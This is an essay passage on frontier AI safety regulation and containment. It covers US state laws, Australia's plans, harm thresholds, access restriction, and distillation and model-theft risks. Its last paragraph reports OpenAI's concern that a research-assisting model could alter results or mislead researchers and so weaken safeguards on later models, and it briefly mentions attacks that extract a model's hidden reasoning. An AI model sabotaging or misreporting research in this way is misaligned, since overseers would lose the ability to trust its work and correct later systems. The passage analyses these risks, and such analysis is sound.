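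Since October 2026, governments have announced more safeguards of this kind than they have enacted. New York has opened a register for large AI developers. From 1 January 2027, these companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will add independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Congress has not passed bills that would create ways to shut down dangerous systems.

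The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contains recommendations for state-set safety standards, continuous outside oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These are not yet law. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or starting date.

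The American state laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions and report failures, whereas nuclear regulators after Fukushima specified what a plant must withstand. Incident reports would still help by showing how often the assumptions behind a safety case fail.

### When the worst consequence is unknown

A reservoir holds a known volume of water, so engineers can compute where it would go if the dam broke and count the people who live there. This limits how much harm a dam failure could do, even if there is no limit on the size of the flood that could reach the dam. A tolerable-risk rule needs a limit on harm, and there is no agreed limit for the worst failure of an AI system.

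Under the Canadian formula, if N is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the permitted annual probability is about 1 in 8 trillion. No test of an AI system could support such a figure, and the formula was not written for such cases. A smaller N would make the target achievable, but the developer would need a reason to believe the harm could not exceed that number.

Proposed laws avoid the problem by setting a minimum level of harm for intervention. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could ask a court to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Officials could use these thresholds to decide when to act, but not to determine how much worse the outcome could be or how small its probability must be.

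Restricting access to a model can limit the harm it does even when nobody knows how capable it is. If twenty vetted people use the model on a computer with no network connection, and read its answers before acting on them, the harm is limited mainly by what those twenty people can do. Lowering a reservoir similarly limits the flood if the dam fails, however weak the dam is. A developer can start with a small group and widen it as evidence accumulates.

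This works only if the restriction would hold against a model more capable than expected. Unplugging a network cable is more likely to do so than a software barrier, which may work only if the model lacks the capability in question.

Restricting access also fails if the capability can spread in other ways. Someone may steal the model's parameters or train a second model on its answers. OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a model trained this way could have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards. In an internal test, the company cut the success rate of attacks that extract the model's hidden reasoning from 54 percent to 0.2 percent. But a copy can also learn from visible answers, including harmless help with code, which a product with many users has to provide. A rival developer may also reach the same capability independently, and then one company's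 restrictions limit only its own share of the harm.

Finally, a model can cause harm during approved use. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a model that helps with AI research could alter results or mislead researchers about experiments. The work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, yet weaken the safety measures on later models. Limiting the number of outside users would not prevent this, because the developer's own staff would be relying on the model.
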